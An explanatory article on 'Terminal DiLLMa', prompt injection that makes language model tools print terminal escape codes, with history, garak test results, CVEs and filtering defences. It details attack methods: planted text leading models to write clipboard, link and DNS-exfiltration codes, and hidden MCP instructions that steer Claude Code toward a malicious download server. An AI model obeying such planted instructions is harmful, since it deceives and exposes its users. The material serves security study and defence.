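# Terminal DiLLMa: prompt injection through terminal escape codes in language model tools

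## Why terminals obey some of the text they display

In December 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text planted in a file or web page can take some control of a user's terminal, the program that displays a command line and interprets the bytes it receives. A language model reads the planted text, follows its instructions, and writes character sequences that the terminal obeys instead of displaying. *Terminal DiLLMa*, Rehberger's post about the attack on the blog Embrace The Red, drew on decades of research into these sequences, and most of what an attacker can do with them was public knowledge long before language models could write them.

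### One stream for text and commands

The first terminals were machines with a keyboard and a printer, or later a screen instead of the printer, connected to a computer by a cable. The computer sent everything down the cable as one stream of numbers. Under the ASCII standard, which dates from 1963, most of the numbers stood for letters, digits and punctuation. Others stood for actions, such as starting a new line or ringing a bell. ASCII reserves the numbers 0 to 31 for these control characters. Number 27, ESC, marks the start of a longer command, called an escape code. The *VT100 User Guide*, the manual for a terminal that Digital Equipment Corporation introduced in 1978, states that control codes produce no displayable character and that a terminal performs the matching function when it receives one.

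Manufacturers at first invented their own codes, so a program written for one terminal misbehaved on another. A common standard appeared in 1976, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) adopted a version of it in 1979, which is why many people still call the codes ANSI escape sequences. The VT100 terminal followed the standard and sold very well. Such hardware has almost disappeared, but the windows in which people type commands today are terminal emulators, programs that imitate it and still receive text and control codes in a single stream.

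*XTerm Control Sequences*, the reference for the terminal xterm by Moy, Gildea and Dickey, describes how a terminal separates commands from text. The terminal classifies each incoming byte as either a control character or a graphic character, the kind that appears on the screen. A control character such as ESC puts the terminal into a different state, in which it treats letters and digits as parts of a command. The terminal returns to displaying text when the command is complete or when it receives a byte that doesn't belong in the command.

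Colour makes a harmless example. To turn the following text red, a program sends five bytes:

| Byte | Character | What the terminal does |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | ESC | Stops displaying and waits for the rest of a command |
| 91 | [ | Expects numbers, then a final character that names the action |
| 51, 49 | 3, 1 | Stores the number 31, which stands for red |
| 109 | m | Ends the code and applies the number as a text style |

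Everything after the `m` is red until another code changes it, such as `ESC [ 0 m`, where 0 means "back to normal". (The spaces in these codes are only for legibility.) If a program sends the red code, the word "Error" and the reset code, it sends fourteen bytes, but the user sees only five red letters.

Byte 109 is an ordinary m, and the terminal treats it as the end of a command only because ESC came earlier. Without the ESC, the remaining bytes would appear on the screen as `[31m` and have no other effect.

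Codes that begin with ESC and an opening bracket form the CSI (Control Sequence Introducer) family. They mostly control the text area. A code ending in m changes colour and style, one ending in H moves the cursor to a given row and column, and one ending in J clears some or all of the screen. Even these can mislead a reader, because a program can use them to overwrite lines already on the screen.

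Operating System Command (OSC) codes start with ESC and a closing square bracket, followed by a number, some text, and a terminator such as the bell character. Number 0 sets the window title to the text, number 8 makes a clickable link whose visible text can differ from its address, and number 52 places text on the user's clipboard. OSC codes can therefore affect the user's desktop outside the terminal's text area. Developers of particular terminals added many of these codes later, and support varies considerably.

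Some codes also make the terminal send a reply. A program can request the cursor's position, and the terminal sends back a row and a column through the same channel that carries the user's keystrokes. Normally the program that made the request reads the reply. If no program is waiting, the characters may appear on the command line as though the user had typed them. In *Terminally Owned*, a talk at the DEF CON security conference in 2023, David Leadbeater singled out these replies as the most interesting thing an attacker can get from documented codes.

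A few control characters cause trouble even without ESC. Leadbeater showed a two-line script that looked harmless when a download tool printed it to the screen, because backspace characters moved the cursor left and later letters covered the earlier ones. The computer still ran the hidden version.

### Raw and escaped codes

ESC is invisible, so programmers write it in source code using printable characters. The code for red becomes `\x1b[31m`, which is eight printable characters starting with a backslash. Other languages and formats write ESC as `\033`, `\e` or `\u001b`, and web addresses use `%1B`. All of these are escaped codes. A terminal that receives the eight characters displays them as text, because none of them is byte 27.

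When a program decodes an escaped code, it becomes a raw code, which contains the real ESC byte. The Python interpreter decodes escaped codes in a script's quoted strings, and the Unix command `printf` decodes them in its argument. So `\x1b[31m` is inert in a text file but becomes active once `printf` has processed it. A person who sees those characters cannot tell from them alone whether a program will later decode them.

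Programs can also convert escape characters into visible text. In the 2023 conference talk *Weaponizing Plain Text*, the security researcher STÖK put raw colour codes into a log file and opened it with several common tools. The text editor vim showed each ESC as `^[`, in caret notation, and the colours did not change. The commands `cat`, `grep`, `tail` and `awk` passed the raw bytes through, and the terminal applied the colours.

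### Attacks before language models

People have used escape codes in attacks since at least the MS-DOS era. An optional DOS driver, ANSI.SYS, handled the standard codes and added one that let a text file change what a key typed. Files known as "ANSI bombs" abused this code. Leadbeater's talk included one disguised as a help file, which contained instructions to display it from the command line. Displaying it reassigned Enter and several other keys to a command that deletes the contents of the hard disk. In a 1994 message to the security mailing list Bugtraq, Palmer recalled that such bombs had been "quite common in the BBS world", meaning the bulletin board systems that people reached by telephone line. The solution was a replacement driver that would not load text into the keyboard buffer. On the same list, John (1994), in *Re: Got this - not sure of authenticity*, pointed out that without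 ANSI.SYS or something like it running, nobody could make a machine execute anything merely by getting its owner to read a file.

That year Unix users met a different nuisance through talk, a service that let one user invite another to chat and wrote the invitation straight onto the recipient's screen. A program called flash.c sent invitations with escape codes in place of the caller's name. The codes reset the terminal, switched its character set and garbled the display so badly that the victim had to log out or close the window. Rob Quinn (1994) posted the source code to Bugtraq in July, in *Wall and talkd pass binary data*. The hacker magazine Phrack also printed it in issue 46, which MITRE's *CWE-150*, a catalogue entry for this type of weakness, dates to 20 September. Quinn had also heard of terminals that would store a string and send it back as if the user had typed it, but he searched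 for such a code in xterm and did not find one. In November matthew green (1994) offered users of the NetBSD operating system a fix in *patch for ntalkd to combat flash.c*. The patch changed the talk service, which printed the hostile text, and left the terminal unchanged.

What Quinn had looked for turned up in H D Moore's survey nine years later. Moore (2003), in *Terminal Emulator Security Issues*, listed nine terminals with their versions and examined what each did with hostile input. "There is nothing new in this paper," Moore wrote, and every main issue in it was a documented feature. Two of the features were serious. One wrote the contents of the screen to a file of the attacker's choosing. The other reported the window title by placing it on the command line, so that an attacker could first set the title to a command and then wait for the user to press Enter. The versions that Moore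 tested behaved as follows with default settings:

| Terminal | Writes the screen to a file | Puts the title on the command line |
|---|---|---|
| rxvt, Eterm | Yes | Yes |
| xterm, hanterm, putty | No | Yes |
| konsole, gnome-terminal, SecureCRT, aterm | No | No |

The survey listed aterm as both affected and unaffected by title reporting, but Moore (2003) clarified the next day, in *Re: Terminal Emulator Security Issues*, that aterm lacked the feature. The affected terminals also differed in what they allowed. Eterm would delete an existing file and replace it, while rxvt would not alter one. With putty, Moore found no way to hide the planted command from the user. Moore thought konsole and gnome-terminal were safer mostly because their developers had written their own code and had not tried to match the enormous feature lists of other terminals.

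Moore also explained how an attacker can use other programs to get escape codes onto somebody else's screen. The Apache web server filtered ESC out of its access logs but not its error logs, so an attacker could request a page with codes in its name and wait for an administrator to display the error log. Moore thought the protection should be in the terminal, because no user can guarantee that every command-line tool strips escape codes. Moore wanted features that interact with files or the command line to be off by default.

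Escape codes planted in logs still worked two decades later. STÖK sent web requests containing codes with the escape character written as `%1B`. The server decoded them and wrote the raw codes to its log, so they took effect when someone displayed the log in a terminal. Some cleared the screen, which could hinder anyone using the log to investigate a break-in. Others created links or filled the clipboard. The outcome again depended on the terminal, and only some terminals warned the user before opening a link.

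Leadbeater's work in 2022 and 2023 focused on the terminals themselves. In a write-up that MITRE dates to October 2023, Leadbeater announced ten CVEs, each a public record of one vulnerability in one product. The flaws could let an attacker run commands, though several required a particular configuration or an action by the user. Many were old. The title-reporting problem from Moore's survey had come back in ConEmu, SwiftTerm and WezTerm. Another flaw, first reported in xterm in 2008, reappeared in iTerm2, mintty and others, apparently because their developers had followed a mistake in xterm's documentation. Leadbeater also collected new ways of getting codes onto a screen, including through domain names, the names of running processes and the history of a software project. Updating a terminal removes the flaws its developers have fixed, but the terminal still obeys codes that change colours,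 move the cursor and clear the screen, because these are among its normal functions.

### From planted text to the screen

Tools built on language models are another kind of program that prints text from strangers. Suppose a developer writes a command-line tool that summarises files. The tool sends a model the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of the file, then prints the summary that the model returns. If the file came from an attacker, it could contain a sentence telling the model to write its answer in red using escape codes. The model may follow that sentence instead of treating it as material to summarise. Security researchers call it prompt injection when a model follows instructions that were placed in material it reads and that its user did not give. Terminals have a similar problem, because they also receive text and commands together and have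 to tell them apart.

The model's answer contains byte 27 (ESC), followed by `[31m` and the summary. The model's provider usually sends the answer in a format called JSON, which writes ESC as `\u001b`, and the tool converts this back to the raw byte when it unpacks the answer. The tool then prints the answer like any other text. The terminal receives ESC, enters its command state, and displays the summary in red. Embrace The Red used a small program that worked this way, and some of the codes it printed did considerably more than change a colour.

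Moore's and STÖK's attacks had to get an ESC character into the log, either raw or in an encoded form that some program would decode. In Terminal DiLLMa, an English sentence in the attacker's file can be enough, so a user who checks the file beforehand with a tool that reveals control characters may find none.

The attack requires the model to output an escape code, either one it composes or one it copies from text it has read. The output must contain the real ESC byte by the time the tool prints it. If the model writes the eight characters `\x1b[31m` instead, the user sees those characters unless the tool decodes them. The tool must also print the output unfiltered. If it replaces each ESC with `^[`, the user sees only some odd punctuation. Even when both conditions hold, the effect depends on which codes the user's terminal supports, as it did for the nine terminals in 2003.

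## The demonstrations of November and December 2024

On 25 November 2024, Leon Derczynski, a researcher at the chip company NVIDIA and the IT University of Copenhagen, published a post titled *LLM output can take over your computer*. The post reported that many language models could write escape codes in both raw and escaped form.

### Testing models for escape codes

Derczynski was also the lead author of the paper that introduced garak, a tool that tests language models for security weaknesses. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) argued that such testing has to work at scale, because models change constantly and anyone online with a decent command of ordinary language is a potential attacker. In a garak test, a probe sends the model a set of prompts, and a detector searches the replies for text the model should not have written.

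garak has three probes for escape codes, and its documentation cites Derczynski's post as their source. One asks the model for escaped codes and one asks for raw codes. The requests vary in the kind of code they seek, such as a link or a clipboard write, and in what the code would do. The remaining probe asks the model nothing and inspects its vocabulary.

A failure on the escaped-code probe is not alarming by itself, because the output becomes dangerous only if a later program decodes it. If a programmer asks how to print red text, `\x1b[31m` is a correct answer. garak therefore puts the raw-code probe in its first tier of importance and the escaped-code probe in its third.

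Quantitative results for these probes appeared in 2026 in AVID, a public database of failures in AI systems. Its "measurement" reports are quantitative evaluations with a stated metric. AVID (2026) gives the raw-code result for Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and both raw-code and escaped-code results for rnj-1-instruct, a model from Essential AI. A reply passes if the detector finds no code in it.

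| Model | Codes requested | Replies | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 | Raw | 58 | 52 | 6 |
| rnj-1-instruct | Raw | 58 | 46 | 12 |
| rnj-1-instruct | Escaped | 51 | 15 | 36 |

The model rnj-1-instruct failed about 71% of the time when the probe tested for escaped codes and about 21% of the time when it tested for raw ones. Raw codes seem harder to get, though the comparison is rough because the two probes use different prompts. All of these prompts ask for the codes openly instead of hiding the request in a document that the model is supposed to summarise, so the figures don't measure how often planted text would succeed.

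The vocabulary probe works differently. A language model builds its text from tokens, which are short strings of characters on a fixed list, its vocabulary. If some tokens on that list contain escape codes, the model has a ready-made way to write them. The probe goes through the list, counts the risky tokens, and gives the model a score of

1 / (n + 1)

where n is the number of risky tokens. The formula comes from how garak counts attempts. It makes one attempt for a harmless token, which always passes, and one for each risky token, which always fails. With three risky tokens there are four attempts and one pass, so the score is 1/4, or 25%. With no risky tokens the single attempt passes and the score is 100%.

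garak's developers wanted a loud alarm for any bad token and a perfect score for none. A simple percentage would not have given them that. Three risky tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 would leave 99.997% of the list clean, and a tester would probably ignore the result. Under garak's formula the first risky token halves the score, while later ones make less and less difference. The score depends only on the vocabulary, so two models that share a vocabulary get the same score even if only one of them ever writes a code. The probe also needs direct access to the token list. It supports only models that the tester loads through software from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and garak leaves it off by default.

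Other testing tools include similar checks. The security company Mindgard, which credits Derczynski and the garak team with the discovery, gives a harmless example in its catalogue entry *AnsiEscaped*, in which a user asks a model to repeat the escaped code for blinking text and the model does so. A companion entry covers raw codes. Microsoft's PyRIT can send a model questions about escape codes and requests to repeat or unescape one. A model that unescapes a code would be doing the decoding that otherwise takes a separate program.

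### How an attacker can obtain a raw code

Derczynski had shown that models could write escape codes, and Rehberger wanted to know whether prompt injection could make them do it. Rehberger recalled on Embrace The Red that nobody knew for certain when the work began, although there was every reason to expect that it could. *Terminal DiLLMa* appeared on 6 December, eleven days after Derczynski's post.

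The simplest method is to tell the model to write the escape code. Rehberger found that this worked well, though in demonstrations it sometimes took a couple of tries. He expected better prompts and better models to make it succeed more often.

Another method uses a code-execution tool, which lets a model write a short program and run it. Rehberger had found this method in earlier work on "ASCII smuggling", which hides messages in Unicode characters that people cannot see. Google's Gemini could not reliably write those characters itself, but it succeeded when it wrote a program to print them. The same method works for ESC because running the program decodes any escaped codes in its source. The model therefore only has to write an escaped code, the kind that rnj-1-instruct produced far more often in garak's tests. The method works only if the application gives the model such a tool and the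 program's output reaches the terminal with the ESC intact.

Late in the testing, Rehberger discovered that models can also read raw control characters. An attacker can therefore put complete escape codes in a file and ask the model to repeat them, which Rehberger found much more reliable than having the model compose them. This attack is somewhat easier to detect, because a cautious user can find the ESC bytes in the file. Anyone who printed the file with `cat` would also trigger the codes directly, as in the attacks on log files. Using a model extends the attack to people who never display the file and only ask for a summary.

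### The test program

Rehberger wrote a small command-line tool in Python as the target. The user supplied a system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and a file, and a November preview version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the reply. In the first demonstration, the user asked the tool to summarise an attacker's file, and the terminal beeped and showed coloured, flashing text.

A fuller version, dillma.py, let Rehberger test both attacks and defences. In one demonstration, the user asked dillma.py to summarise a web page. Instructions on the page led the model to output codes that changed the text colour, moved the cursor, cleared the screen and sounded the bell. The `-v` option made the control characters visible instead of letting the terminal act on them.

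This shows that the whole chain, from planted text to terminal, can work. But Rehberger built the target as well as the attack, and in its normal mode the target had no defence. A developer who had never thought about escape codes could easily have written the same tool, because a Python program prints replies unfiltered unless its developer adds a filter. The post did not establish whether real products had the same weakness. It named models (GPT-4o and Gemini) and terminals (Apple's and the one inside the code editor VS Code), but it did not name any commercial command-line product as vulnerable.

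Rehberger also reports no success rate, only that he got the injections to work "with a few tries". He remarks that the preview model seemed more susceptible to very simple prompt injections than the regular GPT-4o, but again gives no numbers. Newer models have since replaced both, so even a careful count from 2024 would be a poor guide to how often the attack works now.

However, an attacker may not need a high success rate. Someone who plants text on a public page can first test the attack on the same model, and many people may ask for a summary of the page. Suppose, for illustration, that the attack worked once in ten readings. Over twenty independent readings, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The success rate matters much more for an individual user.

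### What the codes did

Rehberger took most of the test cases from the earlier work of Leadbeater and STÖK and turned them into prompt injections. The nine kinds differed greatly in seriousness.

Colours, flashing text, beeps, a new window title and a cleared screen are mostly a nuisance, although clearing the screen can also remove something the user needed to read. Support for these codes varied between terminals. Two related tests could make the words on the screen differ from what the model sent. One put hidden text in the answer, and the other used backspace characters to remove text from view. Another test aimed at denial of service by having the terminal repeat a single character a chosen number of times. Rehberger listed this test but did not describe how it affected any terminal.

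#### Links that carry private data

The link test adapted a known attack on web chatbots. When a chatbot's answer includes an image, the browser requests it from the server at the image's address. If planted text causes the model to add private data to that address, whoever runs the server receives the data. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024), a survey of prompt injection attacks, lists eleven products in which Rehberger had found and reported this weakness, including Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Claude.

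In the terminal version, the model writes a clickable link instead. The link's address contains data from the prompt context (everything the application has sent to the model, such as the user's request, the system prompt and the attached file). A user who sees only the link's visible text may not notice the data. Opening the link sends the data to the attacker's server.

The terminal in VS Code displayed such a link, which showed that a link could contain private data. The data would leave the machine only if the user clicked the link and then confirmed that VS Code should open it. That makes the attack considerably weaker than one based on images, which needs no action from the user, but a user who trusts the summary might well agree. Apple's Terminal did not support clickable links, so this version of the attack did not work there. Rehberger also mentioned links that never end. A link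 needs one code to open it and another to close it, and without the closing code, everything that follows in the terminal becomes part of the link.

#### Writing to the clipboard

Another escape code put text chosen by the attacker on the user's clipboard. A user who believes the clipboard still holds a file name or a harmless command may then paste the attacker's command into the terminal. If the pasted text ends with a newline, the terminal can treat it as though the user had pressed Enter, and the command runs before the user can read it.

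Most of the terminals that Rehberger tested removed the final newline, so the command stays on the line, where the user can notice and delete it. Others kept the newline, and Rehberger showed that the attack could lead to code execution in certain terminals. He does not say in the post how many terminals he tested or which ones kept the newline. Even when the terminal removes it, a user who pastes without looking and then presses Enter still runs the command.

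This is the most serious outcome in the post, since a command that runs with the user's permissions can generally do whatever the user can. It also depends on the most conditions. The model must follow the planted instructions and produce the right code, the terminal must accept clipboard writes and keep the newline, and the user must paste into a command line before copying something else.

#### Lookups from the macOS Terminal

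The remaining effect did not require the user to click or paste anything. Leadbeater had shown at DEF CON in 2023 that an escape code could make Apple's Terminal look up an internet name. Computers use the Domain Name System (DNS) to turn a name such as example.org into a numerical address, and a query about a name can travel to a server that the domain's owner controls. If an attacker owns the domain and private data is added to the front of the name, the query itself delivers the data, even if the user never visits a website.

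Rehberger found that the weakness still worked in December 2024 and combined it with a language model. Planted text could instruct the model to build a name from data in the prompt context and output the escape code that triggers the lookup. The demonstration used Gemini's code-execution tool, which made it easier to produce the escape code reliably. Anything in the prompt context could leak as soon as the terminal processed the answer.

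This effect came closest of those in the post to a complete attack on an ordinary user, because the victim had no chance to refuse it, but it relied on a flaw in a single terminal. A DNS name can hold no more than about 250 characters, so one lookup could carry a password or an access key but not a long document. In July 2026, almost three years after Leadbeater's talk, Security Arsenal's *macOS Terminal ANSI Escape Code DNS Exfiltration* (2026) reported that updates Apple released that year stop Terminal from making these lookups.

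### Where Rehberger placed the attack

Later in December 2024, Rehberger included Terminal DiLLMa in *Trust No AI*, a paper that sorts prompt injection attacks by the three properties security specialists traditionally try to protect, known as the CIA triad. These are confidentiality (keeping private information secret), integrity (guarding information against improper changes), and availability (keeping a system ready for use).

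Rehberger classified the terminal attack as a loss of integrity, because planted text corrupts the model's answer and an application that trusts the answer passes the corruption on. The paper treats attacks on web pages the same way. In those attacks, a model's output can contain code that the browser runs, and Rehberger had used this to take over an account on the chatbot service DeepSeek. For both kinds of attack, Rehberger advised encoding the output for the place where it will appear.

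Integrity describes how the attack begins better than it describes the harm that may follow. The paper's description of the attack mentions leaking data, which is a loss of confidentiality, and the paper puts chatbot links that carry private data in that category. It also recommends caret notation for command-line tools as a protection for availability, which fits the tests that flood or clear the screen.

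Rehberger names the product and says what its vendor did about the problem for many of the chatbot attacks in the paper, but he identifies the target of Terminal DiLLMa only as command-line tools powered by language models.

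## Coding agents and developer tools found vulnerable in 2025 and 2026

On the forum Hacker News, chilipepperhott presented ofc in *Show HN*. The small program sends prompts to a language model from Bash scripts (files of commands for a Unix command line). Early in 2025, Rehberger replied that a model might hijack the user's terminal, and suggested converting escape codes to caret notation before printing, as dillma.py could. Chilipepperhott answered, "That's actually crazy and I'll keep it in mind," and promised to add a disclaimer to the project's page.

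The author added that ofc was mostly generating data at the time, so no untrusted text was going into its prompts. That was a good answer for the author's own use, because an attacker had no way to plant instructions. But someone else might use ofc to summarise a downloaded file, and an attacker who controlled that file could use the same route as in the 2024 demonstrations. A disclaimer doesn't change what the tool prints. The exchange shows that a developer had not known of the problem, but Rehberger did not mention testing ofc, so it doesn't show that an attack on the tool works.

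### Hidden text in Claude Code

A coding agent is a language model tool that reads files, runs commands and edits software for a developer. Many agents also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language model applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that provides tools, along with descriptions that the model uses to decide when to call them. The agent passes the result of each call to the model and may also display it to the user.

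In April 2025, Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* showed that the model and the user could end up reading different things. The security company tested version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with an MCP tool whose description urged the model to call it before answering any question about programming, security or IT. The tool returned an ordinary account of the user's computers, with one sentence in the middle directing Windows users to download Python software from a particular server. The testers put a code for white text before that sentence and a reset code after it.

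The sentence disappeared from the screen, but the model still read it. When the user later asked a question, the model recommended the server named in the hidden sentence. In a real attack, that server would supply malicious software. Trail of Bits found that Claude Code 0.2.76 did not filter escape codes from tool descriptions or output.

In the 2024 Terminal DiLLMa attack, planted English made the model write an escape code that acted on the terminal. In the Claude Code test, the MCP server supplied the escape code, which hid planted English instructions from the user while the model still read them. The attacker no longer has to get the model to produce an ESC character, because an MCP server is an ordinary program and can print a raw code every time. However, the user must first connect the malicious server, and the model must still follow the hidden instructions.

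The white text is invisible only on a white background. The testers' code made the letters white but left the background at the terminal's default colour, so on a black background the sentence is legible and may even stand out. Trail of Bits took white to be the default in most terminals, but many developers use dark themes, and an attacker who doesn't know the victim's theme has to guess.

Trail of Bits also described tricks that work with any theme. Cursor codes can print a reassuring message, such as a report that a code scan found no vulnerabilities, on top of a malicious instruction. Clearing the screen can hide a much longer passage, and adding blank lines afterward may make the user think the window has scrolled. The post also covered deceptive links. Trail of Bits gave sample text for these tricks, whereas for the white text it showed what Claude Code displayed and how the model responded.

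The post gave no severity score and named no fixed version. Trail of Bits thought other command-line agents might have the same weakness. Bagabas's *fix(tui): escape ANSI escape sequences and control characters in tool* made control characters in tool content visible in Crush, another command-line agent.

Claude Code has changed a great deal since the test, and Anthropic has fixed some related problems. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix on 17 April 2026 for transcripts that did not show the full command when it had several lines and the first was a comment (a note that the computer ignores). A harmless comment could therefore distract from what came after it. Release notes from Anthropic (2026) say that in October, Claude Code began to spell out certain control and invisible characters in its JSON output. Users also could no longer approve an action from the list of recently blocked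 actions unless they could read it in full. None of these changes concerns escape codes in MCP output, and the Trail of Bits test is evidence about version 0.2.76 only.

### Four vulnerability records from 2026

Four CVE records from 2026 cover escape-code weaknesses in tools that developers use with coding agents. The table lists their scores under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The same flaw can score differently under versions 3 and 4 of the system, and some records have only one score.

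| Product and record | Published | Affected versions | Repaired in | CVSS 3 | CVSS 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, CVE-2026-35651 | 10 April | 2026.2.13 to 2026.3.24 | 2026.3.25 | 4.3 (medium) | 5.3 (medium) |
| GitHub CLI, CVE-2026-45803 | 15 May | 1.6.0 to before 2.92.0 | 2.92.0 | 3.5 (low) | none given |
| Claude HUD, CVE-2026-47090 | 18 May | Up to 0.0.12 | Code change 234d9aa | 4.6 (medium) | 2.4 (low) |
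| GitHub CLI, CVE-2026-64654 | 6 August | Before 2.97.0 | 2.97.0 | none given | 5.3 (medium) |

#### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, asks the user for approval before it takes an action. Its approval prompts included the title of the tool to be used, which could contain escape codes. According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2026-35651* (2026), an attacker could use a malicious title to falsify what the terminal displayed. The model did not have to write the escape codes, because they arrived in the information about the tool.

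A user could therefore misunderstand what they were approving. OpenClaw also wrote the same titles to its permission logs, which could mislead anyone who later checked what the agent had been allowed to do.

According to OSV's *GHSA-4hmj-39m8-jwc7* (2026), an advisory in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, OpenClaw's developers cleaned the titles at their source and extended the program's removal of escape codes to cover complete CSI codes. The advisory's text gives 2026.3.25 as the first repaired version, but its package data lists 2026.3.28, so a cautious user would install the later one.

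#### Claude HUD

Claude HUD is a third-party plugin that shows Claude Code's context usage, active tools, running agents and to-do list progress, according to ReleaseAlert's *CVE-2026-47090*. The plugin also made clickable links from the current folder's name and the web address of the current branch (a line of development in a software project), without removing control characters from either.

An attacker who controlled the folder name or the address could put escape codes on the screen without involving a model. For example, a developer might download a stranger's project that contains a folder with a malicious name. Mondoo lists possible effects that include forged prompts, clipboard writes, and links that contact the attacker's server when clicked. A forged line could also mislead the user about the agent's progress, which the plugin is supposed to report.

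VulnCheck's *Claude HUD 0.0.12 Terminal Injection via OSC 8 Hyperlinks* credits Katriel Moses with the discovery. VulnCheck scored the attack as local and requiring some existing privileges and an active step by the user, which helps explain its low CVSS 4 score. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47090* (2026) gives the same flaw a medium CVSS 3 score.

#### GitHub CLI

GitHub CLI (`gh`), the official command-line tool for the software-hosting service GitHub, can display the logs of automated jobs that build or test a project. It printed these logs unfiltered, so anyone who could influence a log could send escape codes to the terminal of whoever read it. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45803* gives the example of a job triggered by a pull request, a proposed change to a project. On a public project, a stranger may propose such a change.

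The attack involves no model and is essentially the one on server logs that Moore described in 2003. A developer who opens the log to find out why a test failed could see a false explanation. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45803* describes the impact as limited to what the terminal displays. The description that Tenable reproduces also mentions possible command execution in some terminals, such as screen, a program that manages several terminal sessions in one window.

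The fix in version 2.92.0 covered only the commands that display job logs. In August, OSV's *CVE-2026-64654* (2026) recorded the same weakness in commands that print pull requests, releases, shared snippets and several other kinds of content. Users who updated in May were still exposed through those commands until version 2.97.0.

The August list includes agent tasks, which are jobs that developers give to a coding agent. A model may write part of the text about such a task, so this record is the closest match to Terminal DiLLMa in a widely used product. However, the record describes the content only as "externally controlled" and does not report that anyone made a model write an escape code, so the codes could equally have come from a person.

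### Displaying a file can still run a command

The direct effect in these three tools was mostly a false display. Two flaws in iTerm2, a terminal for macOS, were more serious because just displaying a file could run commands on the user's computer.

Calif, a security group that worked with OpenAI on the project, disclosed the first in April 2026. Displaying a text file with the ordinary command `cat` could run an attacker's program. The program had to be in the user's current folder, but an attacker could put both files in one archive for the victim to download and unpack.

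The flaw was in an iTerm2 feature for working on remote computers. iTerm2 and a helper program on the remote machine exchange messages as escape codes, but iTerm2 did not check that the messages came from a genuine helper. A file could therefore contain fake helper messages, and iTerm2's replies to them ended up on the local command line. Leadbeater had singled out replies from the terminal as a danger three years earlier.

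Calif reported the iTerm2 flaw on 30 March, and a fix was in the source code the next day. But Calif published the details before any stable release included the fix, and a reader objected that users had no practical way to protect themselves. Withholding the details might not have protected users for long, since Calif had rebuilt the attack from the published fix alone. Users got the fix in version 3.6.10, which VPNCentral's *iTerm2 flaw turns terminal text into code execution* dates to 20 April.

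INCIBE's *CVE-2026-41253* (2026) rates this flaw's severity at 6.9 (medium), while CVEfeed's *CVE-2026-41253* (2026), updated a month later, rates it at 7.8 (high).

On 21 November, *iTerm2 Arbitrary Command Execution via Kitty Image Protocol APC Response Injection* (ii4gsp, 2026) described another flaw, in iTerm2's support for images. With the default settings, displaying a crafted file could run commands in all the common shells, the programs that interpret what a user types. iTerm2 had a trust check for OSC codes but did not apply it to the kind of code used here. The image flaw affected versions 3.6.1 to 3.7.8, including the release that fixed the April flaw. Version 3.7.9 fixes the image flaw.

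Neither attack needs a language model, but both matter to people who use language model tools, because a tool that prints unfiltered output can send the same codes to the terminal. A coding agent that runs `cat` normally captures the output and controls what gets printed, so a good filter in the agent can protect a user whose terminal is out of date. Without a filter, the user is safe only if the terminal has no unpatched flaw.

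### What coding agents add

A coding agent displays far more untrusted text than an ordinary command-line tool. In one session it may read project files, web pages, error logs and the results of several MCP tools, most of which the developer has never opened, and an attacker needs to control only one of these sources.

The agent can also act on what it reads by editing files and running commands, often with much of the developer's own access to the computer. Trail of Bits pointed out that an attacker who targets Claude Code knows that the victim is a developer and can try to plant a back door in the victim's software. Anyone who later installs that software may also be affected.

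The developer is supposed to catch such problems by watching the screen. But if an approval prompt appears to ask whether the agent may run a project's tests, and the action behind it is something else, even a user who reads every word will say yes. In the Claude Code test, the hidden text misled the user earlier, by removing the one sentence that might have made them suspicious of the model's next recommendation.

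Escape codes therefore add the most risk for users who read actions before approving them. An attacker would not need to hide anything from someone who approves everything without reading, so the codes would add little. They also add little when software checks the actions, as in Claude Code's auto mode, where an automatic check decides on many actions instead of the user. Codes that falsify the screen should not deceive a check that examines the action itself, although a planted instruction may still influence the model that proposes the action.

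### Severity and known attacks

Most of the scores are low or medium, for sensible reasons. The user has to run a particular command or look at particular output, and the immediate result is usually a false display. For OpenClaw, the scorers counted a limited loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality or availability. For the August flaw in GitHub CLI, they counted no harm to the tool and limited harm to other systems.

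These scores, including OpenClaw's 5.3, leave out the harm that can follow when a user is deceived. If a forged approval prompt persuades someone to allow a command, the command can do whatever the agent's permissions allow. Scoring the flaw as if this always happened would overstate the risk, because the attacker must also expose the agent to a malicious tool, have the agent propose a harmful action, and get the user to approve it. "Medium" is a reasonable rating for the flaw in isolation, but the risk is greater for a developer who relies on approval prompts to control an agent that can reach passwords or live systems.

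The vulnerability records report no attacks on real users. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, adds an assessment of known exploitation to many CVE records. MITRE's *CVE-2026-35651* (2026) shows that CISA entered "none" for OpenClaw on 14 April 2026. For the first iTerm2 flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2026-41253* (2026) shows "poc" (proof of concept) on 20 April, meaning a demonstration was public but CISA knew of no attacks. CISA made both assessments within days of the records' publication, so they cannot rule out later attacks. Victims may also not report such an attack, because they saw nothing unusual on the screen when they approved the forged prompt.

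## How tools can make model output safe to print

A developer can stop the terminal attack when a tool prints the model's answer. Rehberger's Embrace The Red post describing the attack includes two short functions, one in Python and one in Go, that convert control characters to caret notation.

Caret notation spells a control character as a caret followed by the character whose number is 64 higher. ESC is number 27, and 27 + 64 = 91 is the opening bracket, so ESC becomes `^[`. Backspace, number 8, becomes `^H`. For the red word "Error", the conversion works like this:

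| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| The model's answer | ESC `[31mError` ESC `[0m` |
| On the screen without a filter | Error, in red |
| On the screen in caret notation | `^[[31mError^[[0m` |

The second bracket in `^[[` was already in the code. The terminal now receives sixteen printable characters and has nothing to obey.

Line breaks and tabs are also control characters. A filter that converted every control character would print `^J` at the end of each line and run the whole answer together, so most filters leave line breaks and tabs unchanged. The command `cat -v`, which Rehberger recommends for reading log files, does too. But on most Linux systems it replaces every byte above 127 with a printable code, which makes accented letters unreadable, so a tool that prints answers in many languages needs a more selective filter.

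### Encoding by default

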